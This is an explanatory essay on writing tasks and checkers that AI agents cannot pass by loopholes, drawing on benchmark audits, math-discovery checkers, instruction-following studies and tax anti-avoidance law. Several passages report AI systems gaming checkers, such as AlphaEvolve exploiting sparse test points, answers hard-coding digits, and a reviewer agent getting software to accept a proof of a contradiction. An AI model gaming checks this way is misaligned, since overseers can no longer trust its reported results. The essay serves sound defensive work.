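Careful reading of the tests can still miss faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove these faults, and three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems. After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, an OpenAI audit found faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks.

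A correct answer can also stop passing. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one leading agent's measured performance by 28 percentage points. If a task depends on anything outside the author's control, the author should rerun the known correct answer shortly before each evaluation.

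### When a number is the answer

Many HorizonMath problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. One concerns a constant of about 1.77425, defined by a complicated integral. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}} + \frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

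The checker compares an answer with a reference value, usually to 20 digits. Agreement to that many digits is strong evidence. Five known constants, each multiplied by a whole number from −50 to 50, can be combined into about ten billion sums. Roughly a hundred of these might match a given value to five decimal places by chance, but even one is very unlikely to match it to 20.

A program can produce the right digits without giving a closed form, either by calculating the integral numerically or by having the digits hard-coded. "Closed form" is therefore a load-bearing term, and Wang and colleagues define it as a finite expression made from fractions, roots, standard constants such as π, and a named collection of functions. They forbid integrals, infinite series and hard-coded decimals, and use a language model to screen each answer for violations.

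The screening has a large effect on the scores. The table covers GPT-5.6 Sol in two settings, once inside OpenAI's programming tool Codex and once at its maximum reasoning level.

| Setting | Right digits, allowed form | Right digits, forbidden form | Total without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Maximum reasoning | 13 | 16 | 29 |

Codex would have seemed twice as good as maximum reasoning without the screening, but it is slightly worse once the screening is applied. The US standards agency NIST warns more generally that loopholes in evaluations can penalise the models that keep closest to what the evaluator wanted.

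Wang and colleagues warn that the screening model may itself miss a subtle loophole or reject a valid answer in an unusual form. An author could test it with four answers to the same problem. An answer that types out the digits and one that calculates the integral numerically should both fail. The formula above should pass. So should $2E(1/2) - \tfrac12 K(1/2)$, which has the same value and uses two standard functions, the complete elliptic integrals $E$ and $K$. This last answer is a good test because $E$ and $K$ are defined by integrals, so the model might reject it even though the rules allow both functions.

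### Tolerances and gaps

In other tasks, the agent must find an object, such as a set of points or a function, that meets certain conditions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, many of this kind, and found that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in their checkers. One weakness was testing only a limited number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

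Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $(x-0.41)(x-0.49)$ passes because it is negative only between 0.41 and 0.49, where there are no test points. Testing more points would catch this function, but another could still dip below zero between the new points. A system that searches for high scores is likely to find such a function if dipping below zero raises its score.

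A bound on the slope gives a reliable check. The slope of this function is never steeper than 1.1, and every number between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a tested point, so the function can fall at most 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055 below its value at the nearest tested point. If the checker requires a value of at least 0.055 at every tested point, any function with that slope limit that passes is never negative between 0 and 1. The checker will also wrongly reject some valid functions, such as $(x-0.45)^2$, which touches zero but is never negative. Testing more points lowers the required value.

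Tolerances cause a similar problem. Suppose a task asks for ten different points in the plane with as few different distances between them as possible, and the checker treats distances as equal if they differ by less than a millionth. An agent can place all ten points within a ten-millionth of each other. The points are different, but every distance is almost zero, so the checker counts only one distance, even though at most three points in the plane can all be equally far apart. Requiring the points to be at least 1 apart rules this answer out. It doesn't change the fewest distances possible, since enlarging a figure until its closest points are 1 apart keeps the number of different distances the same.

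Rounding errors matter most when a result improves a record by a small amount. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a fast, approximate calculation for the search and an exact one for the final check. The check rounds the solution to fractions, recalculates everything exactly, and replaces each logarithm with a fraction chosen so that the rounding can't overstate the improvement.

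Sometimes an author can't write a good enough checker. Each unsolved problem in FrontierMath Open Problems has its own checking program. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the benchmark dropped two problems in July 2026 because the checkers for them didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. They also point out that such a checker can confirm that a given object is a solution but can't confirm that no solution exists. By the benchmark's own estimate, 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind, and an agent can't pass those honestly.

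### Answers that are hard to guess

Any yes-or-no question fails the constant-answer test, because an agent that always answers "yes" is right whenever the correct answer is yes. Luong, Hwang and colleagues avoided such questions when they adapted 400 competition problems for AI models in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). One original problem asks whether a certain equation, with a positive whole number $n$ on one side, can have infinitely many solutions for some $n$. They changed the equation slightly and asked for the smallest such $n$. The answer, 3, is only slightly harder to guess than "yes".

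A better change is to ask for a count. The original problem asks for all whole numbers from 2 upwards with a certain property, and the answer is "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". A checker would have to recognise that description in any wording. Luong and colleagues instead ask how many numbers from 2 to 2,000 have the property. That range contains 999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2, so the answer is 1,009. This is hard to guess, and a program can check it by comparing two numbers. A wrong description passes only if it happens to cover exactly 1,009 numbers in the range.

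They also name the unit where an answer could be in more than one, for example by asking for an angle "in degrees".

For answers that can't be reduced to a number, they use a language model to judge whether two expressions mean the same thing. The model should accept "all real numbers except −4" when the stored answer is $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$. On 800 answers that humans also graded, it accepted 1 of the 275 wrong ones and rejected 8 of the 525 right ones. A specification's author can test a judge the same way on a smaller set, as long as the set contains both right and wrong answers.

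Even when a task's format makes the answer hard to guess, a correct answer doesn't show that the model proved it. One problem asks for every increasing function $g$ that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions of the form $ax+b$, found $5x$, and declared it the only solution. That answer is correct, but o3 hadn't ruled out functions of any other form. If the author needs a proof, the task has to ask for one, and proofs are harder to judge. Luong and colleagues' automatic proof grader missed the error in an argument that concluded $B \ge C$ from $A \ge B$ and $A \ge C$. It also rejected an original solution that omitted one condition, though a human grader gave that solution 6 points out of 7.

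### Asking for the cheapest answer

The test that takes the most work is to give the wording and the check to another person or model and ask for an answer that passes but would be useless to the author. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt had agents attack candidate proofs, but this test targets the task itself. Any such answer reveals a loophole for the author to close. If the helper finds none, the specification may still have one, and a helper with different instructions is more likely to find it than the same helper trying again.

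Zhu and colleagues tested KernelBench partly in this way. They had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write a test for each, and then checked the tests by hand. They also helped repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The check looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so a query containing it passed even if the database never paused. This had inflated the measured performance by 32.5%. In another part of CVE-Bench, agents had to make a website contact a forbidden server. They succeeded suspiciously often because they could contact the server themselves.

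*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) used AI agents to run four separate reviews of its checking software, each with its own instructions. The agents found two defects. A rounding error made one calculation report 10,000 steps where exact arithmetic gives 10,001. The second defect, which was much worse, was that the software read a printed log to see which axioms a Lean proof had used. A proof can print whatever its author likes, and a reviewer used this to get the software to accept a proof of a contradiction. The repaired version gets the list of axioms directly from Lean, and a permanent test now submits a proof with a fake axiom to check that the software rejects it.

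Every useless answer that once passed should become a permanent test like this. After each change to the wording or the check, the author reruns all the tests, including those for correct answers. In the names example, an author who switched from "no repeats" to "exact match" to reject "Zoe" would see at once that "Cy, Bob, Ann" now fails.

A second checker also helps if it doesn't rely on the first one's interpretation of the task. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) confirms a counterexample about a machine-learning method with two programs that use different mathematical software. It notes that both programs follow the same specification, so a mistake there would affect both. It therefore lists each of the sixteen statements the programs check beside the step of the proof that needs it, so that a reader can compare them. The author of a task can also have someone write the second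 checker from the task's wording alone, without seeing the first. If the two checkers disagree about a trial answer, either one of them has a bug or the wording can be read in two ways.

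## How far to go in closing loopholes by wording

An author can add a clause for every loophole found in testing, but at some point has to stop. A mother who wants her son's room tidy could list the cases: nothing under the bed, nothing behind the door, drawers shut. She could state the purpose, which is that he can find his clothes on Monday morning, and judge the room by that. Or she could have him tell her his plan before he starts. Someone who sets a task for an AI agent has the same options and can combine them.

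### Listing the cases

The best argument for a list is that its results are predictable. Two people who look under the bed will agree on whether anything is there, a program can often do the checking, and the agent can work out in advance whether its answer will pass. Writing a clause also takes little effort per run if one specification serves thousands of runs. Explicit bans reduced gaming in nearly every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, though the bans hardly helped in coding.

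The main argument against relying on a list comes from the study of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's reward to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the right outcome in every possible circumstance, and people almost never manage to write one. Even a contract that looks complete, such as "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", doesn't excuse the farmer if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer if the peas are rotten.

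Some gaps in contracts exist because nobody thought of the case. Others are deliberate, because a clause would take more effort to write than it is worth, because no court could verify whether it was met, or because the parties expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that careful engineering will not remove them.

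Contracts work despite gaps in their wording because they rest on norms outside the text. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A hired mover whose contract covers only boxes would walk around it, because custom and the courts add an implied term about breakages. Adding "don't break anything" to the robot's reward would not be enough, because the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and avoiding the delay could then matter more than saving the vase.

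Today's language models know far more about such norms than the robots of 2018 did, but they may not follow them. Llama-3.1-70B recognised that the user wanted more than one gold ring, yet usually handed over only one. The mover also expects to pay for the vase if it breaks, or at least to feel bad about it.

The argument is strongest for open-ended work, where any situation may arise. It is weaker for a mathematical statement. Finite graphs, for example, have only a few kinds of boundary case, and OpenAI could cover most of them in a page.

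### Long lists and compliance

A list can also become too long for the agent to follow. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

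The effect is larger for a whole answer than for a single requirement. If the misses were independent and equally likely, GPT-4o would meet all 19 requirements in about $0.85^{19} \approx 5\%$ of answers, compared with 78% if it met each requirement 98.7% of the time. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but Yang and colleagues found many that were met less often without any obvious conflict.

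These models date from 2024, but later work finds the same pattern. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that reliable compliance broke down beyond five or six simultaneous constraints in all 15 models tested. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop for nearly all models beyond 15 constraints. The thresholds probably differ because the papers tested different constraints. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and the share of essays that met every rule again fell as the number of rules grew.

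Extra constraints can also make the work worse. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models did worse on the underlying task, such as a mathematics problem, when they had to meet added constraints. Making the prompt longer without adding constraints had a negligible effect.

Most of these experiments use requirements that all apply to every answer. A clause about a boundary case, such as "if the file is empty, say so", applies only when that case occurs, so the results may overstate how much adding such clauses reduces compliance. Models may also follow prohibitions more reliably than other requirements as instructions accumulate. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of earlier findings, describes a study in which compliance with prohibitions hardly fell under these conditions. It also reports that repeating the instruction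 at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

Yang and colleagues also provide evidence on which clauses to keep. They counted a model as guessing a requirement if it met the requirement at least 98% of the time without being told. Models guessed 41% of requirements overall and 71% of those about format, but only 23% of those that apply under some condition, such as a warning about bad weather. An author who needs to shorten a list should therefore cut the general advice on format first and keep the boundary cases. Using an automatic search to choose which requirements to drop shortened the prompts by 41–45% and raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points.

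A requirement left out of the wording still belongs in the check, because a model update can reduce compliance with it. When a developer updated a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. However, testing for unstated details that the agent can't guess caused many of the false rejects in SWE-bench Verified.

### A clause that needs another clause

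Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents ask about details missing from a task. An obvious score is recall, the share of missing details that the agent asks about. An agent could get full marks by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues added precision, the share of its questions that concern a missing detail. The score combines the two:

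$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of the five missing details. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

However, this definition of precision counts a question as relevant even if the agent has already asked it in other words. If the agent adds 200 rephrasings of one of its four good questions to its original 50 questions, 204 of the 250 are relevant. Precision rises to 82% and the score to 81%, even though the precision clause was meant to stop floods of questions.

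Counting each missing detail only once would fix this, since precision would then be 4 out of 250. But this second clause also penalises an agent for making sure it has understood. If an agent asks one good question about each of five details, gets unclear replies and follows up on each, it has found everything with ten questions, yet its precision is 50% and its score 67%.

### Stating the purpose

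The purpose clause in "Load enough paper for tomorrow's meeting" rules out the single sheet without giving a number. Bloom's rule of keeping to the spirit of an Erdős problem works similarly. A purpose clause covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, but its author can't be sure how someone else will apply it. This problem has come up in tax law for decades.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. At the time of *Deans Knight*, its best-known recent case, the rule applied to transactions whose primary purpose was to reduce tax in a way that frustrated the "object, spirit and purpose" of the law (Suarez, 2023, *Implications of Supreme Court's decision in Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*).

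The company Deans Knight had large unused losses but too little income to set them against. Section 111(5) of Canada's Income Tax Act was written to close a loophole that let profitable businesses buy such losses, and it restricts their use after someone acquires control of a company. According to EY's *Supreme Court of Canada applies GAAR in Deans Knight* (2023), the company's transactions shifted control to a third party in effect but technically stayed outside the restriction. Mondaq reports that even the tax agency agreed that the plan did not violate the text.

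The courts disagreed about the section's purpose. The Tax Court held that the transactions were tax avoidance but not abusive, as Courthouse Libraries BC summarises. In 2021 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously held that they were abusive. According to York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023), it reasoned that the text of the section did not fully express its purpose and that the third party had "actual control". In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed by 7 to 1. Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown* reports that nearly $65 million in losses and credits was in dispute and that the majority's judgment ran to 141 paragraphs. The company had claimed the losses and credits for the years 2009 to 2012, so the final decision came more than a decade after the first claim.

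The purpose clause caught a scheme that the specific clause missed. But experienced judges reached opposite verdicts on the same facts, and a company planning something similar in 2009 could not have known which verdict would stand.

The United Kingdom introduced its own rule in 2013. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule* describes its target as arrangements that are within the letter of the law but not what parliament intended, which is very close to the definition of a loophole. The rule limits uncertainty in three ways. First, Ross Martin's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) at a glance* says that the tax authority, HMRC, must show that an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This means HMRC must show that nobody could reasonably disagree with its view that the arrangement is unreasonable. Second, HMRC publishes guidance with worked examples.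 Third, an independent panel gives its opinion before HMRC can issue a final notice.

Some lawyers thought this was not enough. Macfarlanes objected in *The GAAR* (2012) that testing for reasonableness, rather than artificiality, risked "considerable uncertainty" in normal tax planning. Phillips and Stewart, in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013), found the position still "not clear cut" for anyone whose affairs don't match the examples. Both were writing as the rule came in, before anyone had experience of it. The Welsh Revenue Authority, which has a separate rule, tells taxpayers in doubt to exercise caution, so some will presumably give up legitimate arrangements.

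An author can borrow several of these features. They can set a high bar, so that the purpose clause rules out an answer only if no competent reader could think it does the task. That protects unusual but valid work such as Move 37. They can also attach examples of answers on both sides of the line, and keep the specific clauses alongside the purpose clause. The UK left its existing tax rules largely alone, and HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule* describes the new rule as "an additional means" of tackling abuse.

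An author can also measure how predictable a purpose clause is, which is hard to do in tax law. The author has two people, or two different models, separately judge the same dozen borderline answers. If they disagree on four of them, the clause needs more examples or a named person whose decision is final.

### Asking before starting

If an agent can ask questions, the author doesn't need to foresee the gap. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance platform where some of the researchers work. Each agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then had to write the software alone.

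*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from existing agent tasks and let the agent ask a simulated user questions. Trinh and colleagues did the same with database and programming tasks, but removed details the agent could neither find nor guess. The table gives the share of tasks completed in a single attempt for *SWE-Clar*, and in at least one of three attempts for the others.

| Study and model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full details from the start |
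|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, tool-use tasks | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, database tasks | Near 0% | 39% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.4, database tasks | Near 0% | 17% | 86% |

Asking helped in every row, but never as much as a full description. Some of the figures are extreme partly because of how the teams chose their tasks. Pu and colleagues kept only tool-use tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve when given full details, and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

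Much of the remaining gap comes from questions the agents never asked. A typical database task was missing about four details, all of them essential, and Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details. If it found each detail independently at that rate, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. It would then have a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts, close to the 39% it achieved.

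Agents vary widely in how often they ask the user questions. On Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On their programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, its questions fell from 186 to 124 over 300 runs, and the benefit of asking shrank by more than a quarter. They also found that describing a detail vaguely can do more harm than leaving it out. Agents often made a confident wrong guess when the task called for "an appropriate color", but could ask when it didn't mention a colour.

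The timing of clarification matters most when the goal is unclear. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at set points in a run. On the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, against 40% if it never did. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about a missing data source helped until about halfway. Their abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but on their programming tasks, a missing rule supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. When agents on office tasks could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

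An author can avoid this by requiring the agent to ask questions before it starts work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. *CONTRA* (2026) proposes asking only questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. This is the same test that identifies a load-bearing term, but here the agent makes the substitution.

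Agents can also misunderstand the replies, so it helps to have them state their reading of the task before starting. Li and colleagues tested something similar: after the conversation with the client, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the software should do. Depending on the model, the finished software met a requirement 86–91% of the time when the copy's answer about it was right, and 34–68% of the time when the answer was wrong. An author who reads such answers can correct mistakes before the agent spends hours working from them. Aletheia could have stated in one line which kind of convolution it was using, and anyone who knew the conventions of Bloom's site could have corrected it.

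All these studies used simulated users who knew exactly what was missing. A real author may not know, as with several Erdős problems, though a question at least shows there is a decision to make. Clarifying questions also do little to stop an agent that knows what the author wants but prefers an easier reading. Having the agent state its reading might expose this, provided the agent then sticks to it.

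### When to stop

Whether the next clause is worth adding depends on how many answers it would affect. Suppose that over all planned runs it would block $b$ bad answers and reject $g$ good ones. Let $A$ be the extra cost of a false accept over catching the bad answer at once, $R$ the cost of a false reject, and $c$ the cost of writing and testing the clause. The clause is worth adding if

$$bA > gR + c.$$

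Suppose a shop has an agent write 100 product descriptions. Four of them exploit a loophole, and each costs the shop $50 if it gets through. Redoing a good description that was wrongly rejected costs $5. One clause would block three of the four but also reject ten good descriptions. It would save $150 and cost $50, so it is worth adding if that takes less than $100 of someone's time. A second clause would block the last bad description but reject 20 more good ones. It would save $50 and cost $100, so it isn't worth adding.

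Expert review is worth paying for if the harm still expected from bad answers exceeds its price. At $10 a description, reviewing all 100 would cost $1,000 to prevent $50 of damage. For a claimed solution to an open problem, review is usually worth the price. If four in five correct answers miss the intended question, as Aletheia's did, announcing one without review makes sense only if the review costs more than 80% of the harm done by a false claim. Adding a clause can also save the time that experts would spend on answers to the wrong problem.

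The hardest number to estimate is the share of passing answers that are bad. An author can have an expert read the first 20 answers that pass, but finding no loophole among them is weaker evidence than it seems. If 14% of passing answers were bad, a sample of 20 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 clean answers. If accepting a bad answer would do serious harm, it is safer to review every answer that passes. The author also needs to repeat the estimate when the model changes, because a stronger model may find loopholes that the earlier one missed.
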